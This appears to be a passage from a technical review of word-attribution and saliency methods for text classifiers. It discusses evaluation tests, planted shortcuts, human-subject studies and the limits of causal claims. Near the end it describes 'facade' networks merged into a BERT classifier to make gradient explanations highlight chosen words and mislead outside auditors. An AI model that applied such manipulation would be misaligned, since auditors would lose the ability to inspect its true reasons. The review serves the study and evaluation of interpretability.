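| AttCAT | 0.280 | 0.340 |
| Random | 0.258 | 0.293 |
| CAM | 0.243 | 0.332 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.234 | 0.396 |

The figures are F1 scores for individual tokens. On SST, both CAM methods score below the random baseline, but the comparison favors the baseline. CAM, Grad-CAM and the other existing methods had to choose three tokens per sentence, while the random baseline marked every token with a fixed probability and could choose more. If people marked three tokens out of 20, choosing three at random would give an F1 of 0.15 on average, and marking all 20 would give 0.26. A score of 0.24 from three tokens is therefore probably better than chance.

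It is also unclear which version of Grad-CAM produced these numbers. The paper cites Grad-SAM as its source but describes using gradients at the final hidden layer. For a classifier that reads only the classification token, those gradients are zero at every word. The same method did best of all the existing methods on hate speech, so we can't judge Grad-CAM in general from the SST result either.

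*Learning to Explain* defends human rationales as a more principled standard than deletion tests, partly because deleting words creates unnatural texts. That is a real problem, but human rationales don't show which words the classifier used. ExpNet learns to predict what people would highlight, and nothing in its training penalises it for highlighting "wonderful" when the classifier relied on the director's name.

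### Texts that nobody would write

Deleting "wonderful" from "dull plot but wonderful acting" leaves "dull plot but acting", and a classifier trained on complete reviews has seen few texts like that. If its prediction changes, "wonderful" may have been important evidence, or the classifier may handle broken sentences badly. Poerner and colleagues raise this objection to the test that Arras and colleagues introduced.

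*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) develops the objection further. It notes that past evaluations typically removed words entirely or replaced them with fixed values, and it argues for using altered texts that still resemble the training data. Part of its argument is that a reader who sees "wonderful" highlighted will assume the model used the word as evidence, not that the prediction changed because the text without it was unlike the training data.

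Suppose a classifier assigns an 80% probability to the negative label for any badly damaged text. Deleting almost any set of words from a positive review will then lower the probability of its label, and every attribution method will look good. In a review that the classifier confidently labels negative, the same deletions will change little, and every method will look bad. Averaging over both kinds of review would hide that the test mostly measured how the classifier responds to damaged text.

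One possible solution is to include masked texts in the training data so that the classifier is used to gaps. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, provide some indirect support for this. They studied LIME, an attribution method that repeatedly hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. They hid words from BERT using either its mask token or its unknown-word token. In one test on SST, LIME found the important tokens with a precision of 0.88 using the unknown-word token and 0.62 using the mask. The unknown-word token did better in almost all settings, though sometimes only slightly. They suggest this is because BERT had encountered that token, but not the mask, while learning the task.

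However, training on masked texts produces a different classifier, and a map that passes the test on the new classifier may not be faithful to the old one. The training labels could also be wrong for some masked texts. For example, "Dull plot but acting" would still be labeled positive, which might teach the classifier to rely on "acting".

Another reply is to delete the same number of words at random and subtract the resulting drop in accuracy. If deleting a method's top four words lowers accuracy by 19 points and deleting four random words lowers it by 8, the choice of words accounts for 11 points. Arras and colleagues included this comparison, but the results for Grad-SAM and Contrast-CAT don't include it. The comparison still isn't quite fair, because random deletions often remove words like "the", while attribution methods tend to pick adjectives. Losing adjectives may confuse a classifier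 more or less than losing articles, so deleting random adjectives would be a stricter control.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues begin with a case similar to that of the developer and the famous director. For the same SST sentence and BERT classifier, one method gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token, two gave it the lowest, and a fourth put it in the middle. Such disagreement is common. According to Sarpong and Commey, an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

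To find out which methods to believe, Bastings and colleagues trained classifiers on data with planted cues. They copied some texts from a dataset, inserted invented tokens that determine the label, and added the copies to the original data, making it 20% larger. There were three kinds of cue:

- a single token that gives away the label;
- a token that does so only if a second token also appears in the text;
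- a pair of tokens whose order determines the label.

The classifiers were then tested on texts where only the planted cue predicted the label. Those trained with the cues were at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained on the original data alone reached 50%, which is chance. This makes it reasonably certain that the planted tokens decided these predictions, so a faithful map should rank them highest. Precision is the share of planted tokens among the map's top one or two tokens.

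The study used SST, IMDB and a set of toxic comments. It compared BERT with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one token at a time. The results for SST were:

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
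| Gradient × embedding | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Integrated gradients, in this version, averages the gradient along a path from a text of masked or unknown tokens to the real one.

The ranking nearly reverses between the two networks. Gradient length works best for BERT and worst for the LSTM, where it typically finds only one token of a pair. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding works well for the LSTM and badly for BERT. When the cue is a single token, all methods find it in the LSTM almost every time, so a test with only such cues would have missed most of the differences.

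Details that papers often leave out also affected the results. For BERT, averaging the numbers in the gradient instead of taking its length lowered the precision on a single token in SST from 0.99 to about 0.4. Positive and negative numbers can cancel in an average.

This test didn't include any CAM-type methods. The poor result for gradient times embedding is a reason for caution about AttCAT and Contrast-CAT, which also multiply vectors by their gradients. But they do so in every layer and also use attention, so they might do better or worse. The same test would be easy to run on both, and it would evaluate Contrast-CAT on something its selection step doesn't directly optimize for.

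Some real reviews contain cues like the planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT classifiers trained on IMDB learned to ignore most of a review if it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". In most reviews, though, the evidence is spread over many words, and a method that finds one decisive token might still misjudge the relative importance of twenty weak ones. The results also come from only one training run per classifier.

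### Reviews joined together

Poerner and colleagues avoided broken sentences in another way. They split the test texts into sentences, shuffled them and joined ten at a time into new documents. A document might combine praise for one restaurant with complaints about another. If the classifier labels it positive, the word with the highest score should come from a positive review, and they measured how often it did.

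They tested five networks on Yelp reviews and newsgroup posts. One was a text CNN with filters five words wide, max pooling and a linear output layer. These are some of its results:

| Method | Yelp | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Omitting one word | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Omitting seven words | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Length of the gradient of the logit | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Gradient × embedding, logit | 0.86 | 0.89 |
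| Gradient × embedding, probability | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The omission method scores each word by how far the logit falls without it, which makes it a one-word deletion test. On Yelp it did slightly worse than picking a word at random. With max pooling, another word can supply the maximum when the best match is deleted, and a document with several positive sentences has many such substitutes. The newsgroup documents have fewer sentences on the predicted topic, and so fewer substitutes, and omission works well there. A text CNN's prediction can therefore depend on words that a one-word deletion test scores as unimportant.

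On Yelp, using the probability instead of the logit raised the result for gradient times embedding from 0.86 to 0.95, probably because the probability depends on the difference between the two logits.

Poerner and colleagues didn't include a method called CAM, but for this CNN one of their methods is very close to HiResCAM. Let $N_k$ be the n-gram that filter $k$ picked out, and let word $t$ be in its $j$-th position. Then, as long as the filters' pooled values are positive, the score of word $t$ is

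$$\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t} = \sum_{k:\,t\in N_k} w_k^c\,\mathbf{u}_k^{(j)}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t$$

HiResCAM gives each n-gram the filter's value times its output weight. Splitting that value into one part for each word gives these terms, apart from the filters' constants. So the results of 0.86 and 0.89 are good evidence for HiResCAM on max-pooled networks, provided the word scores come from this split, not from dividing the value equally among the words. They don't support ordinary Grad-CAM, which also gives scores to n-grams that pooling discarded.

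Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that the correct answers in this test are approximate. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and a method that correctly highlights a word there loses a point. This affects all methods, so comparisons between them are more reliable than their individual scores. Random choice succeeds two thirds of the time on Yelp, which leaves less room for methods to differ than on the newsgroup posts.

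### Randomised weights

A more basic check is whether a map depends on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. One version starts at the output and randomises more and more layers, while another randomises a single layer at a time. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining anything the network learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a related check that compares the original maps with those from a second network trained on shuffled labels.

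According to the same review, Guided Grad-CAM failed this check on images because its maps don't depend on the network's parameters. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens Grad-CAM's coarse map by multiplying it by the output of another method, guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation also failed the check, so the failure doesn't necessarily count against Grad-CAM itself.

For a text CNN with average pooling, the effect of randomising the output layer can be calculated from the CAM formula. The scores for "slow start wonderful end" were −2, 0, 4, 0, with output weights of 1 for the praise filter and −1 for the complaint filter. Random weights of −0.3 and 0.8 would change the scores to 1.6, 0, −1.2, 0, making "slow" the strongest evidence for a positive label. But random weights of 0.5 and 0.2 would give 0.4, 0, 2, 0, and the map would still highlight "wonderful". In both cases the filters are still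 the trained ones, which respond only to "slow" and "wonderful", so the other two words score 0 whatever the output weights are. A fair check needs many random draws and has to randomise the filters as well.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the check also depends on the data. Its experiments used pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed the check in this setting. A method may therefore fail on ordinary photographs partly because a single object dominates the picture, so even a random network's map tends to highlight it. A short review with one striking adjective might cause the same problem.

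*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) extended the check to text classifiers. On images, it found that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomised weights. For some, the rank correlation with the original map fell almost to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised. Grad-CAM and its relatives don't modify the gradients, so they would probably pass on text too. But passing doesn't show that a method's scores are right, because they could change completely with the weights and still be wrong.

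Han and colleagues used a simpler check on sentiment classifiers, calculating the rank correlation between the map for one class and the map for another. The correlation was 1.00 for attention and attention rollout, because these methods don't use the class. It was between 0.08 and 0.28 for Grad-SAM on the four BERT classifiers, and below 0.05 for AttCAT and Contrast-CAT. With only two classes, signed maps should have a correlation close to −1, since evidence for one label is usually evidence against the other. The tables group all values under 0.05 together, so they don't show whether any method came close to −1.

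The 1.00 for attention means that its map of a review would be the same whether we asked why the review is positive or why it is negative. Even so, attention had a higher AOPC than Grad-SAM on all four datasets in the deletion tests.

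## What people learn from highlighted words

Deletion tests and planted shortcuts compare word scores with the model's behaviour, but it takes experiments with people to show whether someone who reads a highlighted review gets a correct idea of the classifier. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ran three such experiments on nine methods, including Grad-CAM-Text, their version of Grad-CAM for max-pooled networks. Participants used the highlights to answer questions that had a correct answer, rather than rating the highlights.

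### Nine methods and three tasks

One text CNN labelled Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Another sorted abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, into computer science, mathematics and physics. The nine methods each chose up to three words or n-grams per text as evidence:

- two baselines that picked words or n-grams at random;
- LIME, which scores words by hiding random sets of them;
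- layer-wise relevance propagation, in one version for words and one for n-grams;
- DeepLIFT, which passes back the difference between the output for the text and the output for a blank one, also in two versions;
- Grad-CAM-Text;
- decision trees trained to imitate the network's final layers, which select n-grams whose filter values pass the trees' thresholds.

Each task used 100 texts from each dataset, half of which the network had misclassified. Three of the 367 crowd workers answered each question about the reviews, and one of the 121 graduates and postgraduate students answered each question about the abstracts. A correct answer scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not. A wrong answer scored −1 or −0.5, and "no preference", where the task allowed it, scored 0. If all participants were confident, an average of 0.65 would mean that 82.5% of the answers were correct.

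| Method | Better model: reviews | Better model: abstracts | Predicted class: reviews | Predicted class: abstracts | True class: reviews | True class: abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random n-grams | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
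| Relevance propagation, n-grams | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

### Choosing the better model

In the first task, participants saw the same text twice, each time with the evidence from a different network highlighted, and chose the network that seemed more reasonable. Both networks had predicted the same class, so participants could compare them only by their highlights. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had made one network worse on purpose. For the reviews, they trained it for one pass through the data instead of eight, which gave it an F1 of 0.81 instead of 0.90. For the abstracts, they trained it on one narrow subject per class,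 such as quantum physics for all of physics, which gave it an F1 of 0.85 instead of 0.94.

On the reviews, Grad-CAM-Text scored highest, but its 0.07 was not significantly different from the 0.02 for random n-grams. The three workers who answered each question agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. The task may have been too hard for any method, though, because the undertrained network still classified most reviews correctly and may have relied on many of the same words as the better one.

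The highlights were more useful on the abstracts, at least when both networks were right. In those cases, the n-gram versions of relevance propagation and DeepLIFT scored 0.24 and 0.22, while Grad-CAM-Text scored −0.04. When both networks were wrong, no method was clearly better than the others.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also noticed that when two explanations made about equally good sense, people preferred the one with more highlighted text. This probably hurt the decision trees, which often gave fewer pieces of evidence for the better network. Participants also said they sometimes marked a network down for odd-looking highlights, such as those where one sentence ended and the next began, although such highlights can still be faithful.

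### Guessing the predicted class

The second task showed participants only the evidence and asked which class the text belonged to. The score depended on whether they chose the class the network had predicted, always with a probability above 90%. On the reviews, LIME scored 0.69 and Grad-CAM-Text 0.65, a difference that was not significant. On the abstracts, LIME scored significantly higher, at 0.70 against 0.53. Even random n-grams scored 0.29 on the abstracts, where confident blind guesses among three classes would average −0.33, which suggests that a few fragments of an abstract are often enough to tell its field.

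Grad-CAM-Text did as well on misclassified reviews (0.66) as on correctly classified ones (0.64). So when the network labelled a complaint positive, the highlighted words usually still looked positive. People can therefore learn from highlights which class a model chose without learning that the model is poor.

As with the lexicon test, a high score in this task doesn't show that the network used the highlighted words.

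### Correcting uncertain predictions

The third task used predictions with a probability below 70%. Participants saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and up to three pieces each of evidence and counter-evidence, but not the text. They had to guess the true class. The averages are close to zero, but they hide a large difference between correct and incorrect predictions:

| Method | Reviews, network right | Reviews, network wrong | Abstracts, network right | Abstracts, network wrong |
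|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random n-grams | 0.54 | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.25 |
| LIME | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.31 | −0.34 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.51 | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.45 |
| Relevance propagation, n-grams | 0.60 | −0.43 | 0.60 | −0.26 |

Someone who accepted every prediction would gain as much on the correct half as they lost on the incorrect half. The scores for reviews roughly follow this pattern, even with random highlights. On the abstracts, Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.27 higher than random n-grams when the network was right and 0.20 lower when it was wrong. This would fit if Grad-CAM-Text's evidence made people more willing to accept predictions, whether right or wrong.

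Relevance propagation with n-grams had a similar gain on correct predictions and almost no loss on incorrect ones. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give an example in which the network assigned an abstract a 48% probability of being physics and 7% of being computer science. The evidence for physics included "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients", both phrases from machine learning. A participant confidently and correctly chose computer science. The evidence was useful here because it didn't fit the predicted class. LIME usually found convincing words for both sides, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suspect this left people undecided.

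### Predicting the model's answers

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict what it will do with a new text. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with 32 trained undergraduates and a recurrent neural network that classified sentences from film reviews. In one test, the students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its answers for new sentences. They then studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other test, they saw a sentence with the network's prediction and predicted its answer for a version with some words changed, first without an explanation and then with one.

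The network was wrong on half of the examples, so students couldn't succeed by simply giving the correct sentiment. Each student worked with one of five types of explanation:

- LIME, shown as a list of five words with their weights;
- Anchor, which gives words that are enough to make the same prediction very likely;
- the most similar example from a set of prototypes;
- a series of word changes that reverses the prediction;
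- a combination of all four.

Without explanations, the students correctly predicted the network's answers for text 62.7% of the time. LIME raised this by 0.99 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8.6 to 10.6. None of the other methods made a significant difference on text, though the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. On a task with tables of personal data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 points, which was significant.

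A list of word weights may not show that changing those words would reverse the prediction. For example, the network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. LIME listed five words, each with a weight below 0.04, compared with a baseline of 0.91 that didn't depend on any of them. Changing three of those words made the prediction negative. The students had no reason to expect this from the weights, and only 7 of 13 answers across all the methods were correct.

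Experiments like these are expensive, so some researchers now use language models instead of human participants. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), telling a language model which words had the highest attribution scores barely improved its predictions of another model's answers, and sometimes made them worse. Whole sentences helped more, perhaps because single words lacked context. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can predict answers without using the explanations, so these results can't replace tests with people.

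### Accepting wrong predictions

In practice, people often see highlights next to a recommendation that they can accept or reject. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to judge the sentiment of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews with help from a RoBERTa classifier, a relative of BERT. (This Bansal is not Hase's co-author.) They chose reviews on which the classifier was 84% accurate, about as accurate as a person. About 100 people worked in each condition, and all except an unassisted group saw the prediction and its probability. Some also saw LIME highlights for the predicted class, or for both classes. In two other conditions, the highlights covered both classes only when the classifier was less certain. LIME produced the highlights in one of these conditions, and in the other, one of the researchers picked a convincing phrase for each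 class.

On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate without help, 89% when shown the classifier's prediction and its probability, and 88% when highlights for the predicted class were added. For either set of reviews, no type of highlight significantly improved accuracy over showing the prediction and probability alone. Highlights for the predicted class tended to make people more accurate when the classifier was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews, which suggests that they led people to accept its mistakes.

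On the book reviews, however, the same highlights raised participants' accuracy by 5% when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that its mistakes on books were easy to spot, so participants learned to trust it less. Participants also found out after every review whether their answer was correct, which users of a real system seldom do. Each set had only eight wrong predictions, so a 5% change is less than half a review per person. There is some evidence that highlights make people accept mistakes, but it is inconsistent.

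The probability was hard to improve on because it already warned of most mistakes. Seven of the eight mistakes in each set were among the 25 reviews on which the classifier was less certain. Few people used the explanations as a check. Bansal and colleagues coded how participants described their approach, and 29 mentioned using explanations to read faster, while only 17 mentioned using them to check the model's reasoning. These participants included some who had been given written explanations for law-school admission questions.

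People also make mistakes by rejecting correct advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets, including these beer and book reviews, using the conditions without explanations. When people disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it 34% of the time, and they rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Since correct advice was more common, people got about 14% of all cases wrong by ignoring it and about 3% wrong by accepting wrong advice. A highlight that makes people more willing to agree could therefore raise overall accuracy while making the classifier's mistakes harder to catch.

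Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found that highlights had no significant effect on how often people accepted an AI's mistakes. Their 95 participants judged whether tutors' replies to students were effective praise, with labels from GPT-4. GPT-4 had marked the highlighted passages itself when asked to explain its label, so the highlights were not attributions. When the label was wrong, experienced tutors also gave the wrong answer 66% of the time with the label alone and 65% with highlights. For other participants, the figures were 76% and 79%. Written reasons significantly increased these errors. Neither type of explanation improved accuracy. Highlights raised the average time per reply from about 6 or 7 seconds to between 11 and 13.

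In *HoT* (2025), people checked language models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions. They decided about 15 seconds faster when the supporting facts were highlighted, but the highlights also tended to make them believe that an answer was correct.

### Ratings and usefulness

Asking people which explanations they find helpful is much easier than testing what they learn, but their answers can be misleading. The students in Hase and Bansal's study gave LIME the highest average rating for text, 4.78 out of 7, although it hardly improved their predictions. Their ratings also didn't reliably predict whether they would get the next answer right. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, 53% of participants found the researcher's highlights for beer reviews useful, compared with 38% for LIME's under the same display rule, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

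People can also give higher ratings to an explanation that isn't about the classifier. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, showed 166 people two explanations of why a review was genuine or fake. One highlighted words using layer-wise relevance propagation, and the other was text written by a language model. Average ratings ranged from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction, on a scale from −2 to 2 where positive numbers favour the written text. Participants often found the highlights arbitrary, and one asked for a short note saying why the words were relevant.

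Naveed and colleagues point out that highlights may suit sentiment analysis better than fake-review detection, because genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary. They did not measure people's decisions or the faithfulness of the explanations. Their prompt told the language model to decide whether a review was fake and to justify the decision with the kinds of cues that people had named in interviews. A second prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy" version. The language model's explanation could therefore be easy to understand but give reasons that had nothing to do with the classifier behind the highlights.

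## From influential words to claims about reasoning

The developer who suspected that a classifier depends on a famous director's name might compute a map of the review and find the name at the top. Even if the map is good evidence that the name added to this score, it may be only weak evidence for the much stronger claim that the classifier judges films by their directors.

### Four claims about a highlighted name

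The classifier gave the positive label a probability of 93%, so the positive logit is about 2.6 higher than the negative one. Suppose the name's score makes up 1.2 of this difference. The developer could then make any of the following claims, each stronger than the one above it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The name's position contributed 1.2 to the logit difference | A map whose scores are terms in the output layer's own sum |
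| Replacing the name would change the label | The classifier's output for the edited review |
| The classifier relies on directors' names | The same kind of edit in many reviews, compared with edits to other words |
| The classifier infers a film's quality from its director's reputation | Texts on which rival accounts predict different outputs, and interventions inside the network |

CAM can establish the claim about the position if the network uses average pooling, and HiResCAM can establish it if the network uses max pooling with a linear output. In a transformer, the claim would still be only about a position, whose vector also contains information from other words.

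To find out whether the label depends on the name, the developer has to edit the review. With one-word filters and average pooling, replacing the name with a word that no filter responds to would lower the difference to 1.4 and the probability to 80%, so the label would stay positive. If the name also contributes 1.2 in a review that starts with a difference of 0.5 (62%), the same edit would lower the difference to −0.7 (33%) and change the label. With max pooling, the difference could fall by less than 1.2 because another word may supply a filter's maximum once the name is gone.

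A changed label is evidence about only one review. The name might matter there only because it stands next to "masterpiece" and one filter covers both words. Even if replacing names lowers the logit in hundreds of reviews, there are several possible explanations. The network may have memorised a few names from its training reviews, or it may treat the names as signs of a genre that reviewers like. If it used reputation, the name of an acclaimed director who never appears in the training reviews should also raise the score.

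In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) arrange claims about language models on a similar ladder, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened for one specific input. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the next. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. Predicting refusals from a layer's activations shows that the layer contains the information, but not that it computes the refusal. If changing the activations changes the refusals, researchers have shown an effect on the prompts they tested, but not that they have found the mechanism or that the effect will hold for new prompts.

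The developer's four claims don't match these rungs exactly. Joshi and colleagues put questions about a single input at the top because the answer is usually unobserved, but the developer can run the classifier on the edited review. Sarpong and Commey also separate attribution from causal effects. They describe most attribution scores as associations relative to a chosen reference and regard confusing these associations with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation.

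### Two classifiers with the same map

The last claim in the table is the hardest because different computations can produce the same word scores. Let $g$ be 1 if "good" is in the text and 0 if it isn't, and let $n$ do the same for "not". One classifier computes the positive logit by adding up the words. Another adds a bonus of 4 when the text contains neither word:

$$S_{\text{add}} = 2g - 3n, \qquad S_{\text{bonus}} = 2g - 3n + 4(1-g)(1-n)$$

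| | Adding | Adding with a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "not good" | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient for "good" | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient for "not" | −3 | −3 |
| Logit without "good" | −3 | −3 |
| Logit without "not" | 2 | 2 |
| Logit without either word | 0 | 4 |

For "not good", both classifiers have the same logit and the same gradients. In both, gradient times value gives "good" a score of 2 and "not" a score of −3, and deleting either word alone has the same effect in each classifier. Only deleting both words reveals the difference. Yet on a neutral plot summary, the classifier with the bonus would confidently predict positive, while the other would not.

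A text CNN with a hidden layer could easily contain such a bonus. One hidden unit that computes $\max(0, 1-g-n)$, with an output weight of 4, gives the same results for all four combinations of words. For "not good", the unit's output and gradient are both zero, so no method that uses only the gradients and activations for this text can detect what the unit would contribute to other texts.

Shapley values do distinguish these two classifiers, because their calculation includes the empty text. The values are 2 and −3 for the adding classifier, and 0 and −5 for the one with the bonus. But other pairs of classifiers have identical Shapley values, including pairs that handle negation completely differently.

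### When "good" counts against the positive label

In the adding classifier, "not" subtracts 3 whatever the other words are. In a second classifier, "not" matters only when "good" is present, so the logit is $2g - 3gn$. The gradient for "good" is then $2 - 3n$, which is 2 when "not" is absent and −1 when it is present. A third classifier, $5g - 6gn$, has the same form with larger coefficients.

| | $2g-3n$ | $2g-3gn$ | $5g-6gn$ |
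|---|---|---|---|
| Logit for "not good" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Logit for "good" | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Logit for "not" | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradients for "good" and "not" in "not good" | 2, −3 | −1, −3 | −1, −6 |
| Shapley values for "good" and "not" | 2, −3 | 0.5, −1.5 | 2, −3 |

The negative gradient for "good" in the middle column is correct. Deleting "good" from "not good" raises the logit from −1 to 0, so in this phrase the word does count against the positive label. But this doesn't mean that the classifier treats "good" as a negative word. Averaging over many reviews can also mislead. If half of the reviews contain "good" and half "not good", the average gradient is 0.5, which makes "good" look like weak praise even though its effect isn't weak in either phrase.

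The Shapley value of "good" in the same column is positive because it averages the effect of adding "good" to an empty text (+2) and to "not" (−1). The two methods give different signs because they measure different things.

The Shapley values in the outer columns are the same, although one classifier subtracts points for "not" and the other uses "not" to reverse "good". A text of 20 words has 20 scores, but its words can be kept or deleted in 1,048,576 ways, and a classifier can give a different output for each. Testing another phrase can distinguish the two classifiers. If both treat "bad" as the opposite of "good", the one that subtracts points gives "not bad" a score of −2 − 3 = −5, and the one that reverses gives it −5 + 6 = 1.

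### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider someone who wants to know how a model's output responds to small changes in one feature and who has only the attribution scores to go by. The main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a baseline $\mu$, such as a blank input or the training data:

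$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the score that feature would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values.

The theorem also requires continuous features and a baseline that includes values outside the small range of interest. Finally, the set of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and bend as needed outside it. Neural networks generally are. Under these conditions, any test based only on the scores satisfies

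$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A test might use these scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. Its specificity is then its worst-case chance of recognising a rising model, and its sensitivity is its worst-case chance of recognising a falling one. Tossing a coin achieves 50% on both, and no test based on these scores can guarantee a better combination.

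Two average-pooled networks with one-word filters illustrate the reason. Suppose a number $z$ in each embedding measures the strength of praise. One network has the filter $\max(0, z)$ with weight 1. The other has the filters $\max(0, z)$ and $\max(0, z-0.5)$ with weights 3 and −4.

| CAM score | Neutral word ($z=0$) | "good" ($z=1$) | "superb" ($z=1.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
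| Two filters | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both networks give "good" a score of 1, which correctly predicts the effect of replacing it with a neutral word. But replacing it with "superb" raises one network's logit and lowers the other's, and the score for "good" doesn't predict which will happen.

CAM doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions. The definition requires scores to match the formula for every baseline, and CAM's can't because it has no baseline. In these two networks, its scores do match the formula when the baseline is a text of neutral words, after division by the number of words, and they are linear because the logit is a sum over words. However, the theorem also assumes that some models can respond to one position while ignoring the others, which the network can't do because its filters are the same at every position. The example shows that CAM has the same weakness anyway.

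One can also treat the values in the last feature maps as the features. The logit is linear in these values, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, so the theorem doesn't undermine the claim that a position contributed 1.2.

Grad-CAM isn't complete because it removes negative values, and Grad-SAM and AttCAT aren't complete because they don't divide up the logit. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to these three methods, but they have no guarantee of their own. Bilodeau and colleagues do prove a guarantee for plain gradients, which can always distinguish a model that is sensitive to a feature from one that isn't, if the change is small enough. In the example, the gradients at "good" are 1 and −1, which correctly predict the effect of slightly stronger praise. But an edit replaces a whole word, and the gradient of −1 would wrongly predict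 that replacing "good" with a neutral word raises the logit.

Because a worst-case result might not matter for the networks people train, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied simple random polynomials, for which the sign of a complete and linear score was wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to chance. The experiments didn't include text, and the methods could well perform better on reviews, because a word is a far larger part of a sentence than a pixel is of a picture.

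They advise defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. For a 200-word review, deleting each word in turn takes 200 runs and deleting each pair takes 19,900, so the developer would have to choose which combinations to test.

### Gradients altered on purpose

Some developers may not want others to see their classifier's reasons. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) imagined a company that has to let outsiders audit its model. They trained a small extra network, called a facade, to have almost no effect on the predictions but very large gradients at chosen words, and then merged it with a BERT sentiment classifier.

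This is possible because a function can be steep without being large. Adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a logit never changes it by more than 0.01, but the slope of this term reaches 10, which would mostly hide a real effect with a slope of 2.

One facade highlighted the first word of every sentence, and another highlighted common words such as "the" and "of". The table shows how often one of these words had the highest score in sentences from SST.

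| Method | First word: original | First word: merged | Common word: original | Common word: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × embedding | 8.3% | 99.5% | 13.9% | 97.2% |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 7.9% | 98.3% | 12.5% | 95.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

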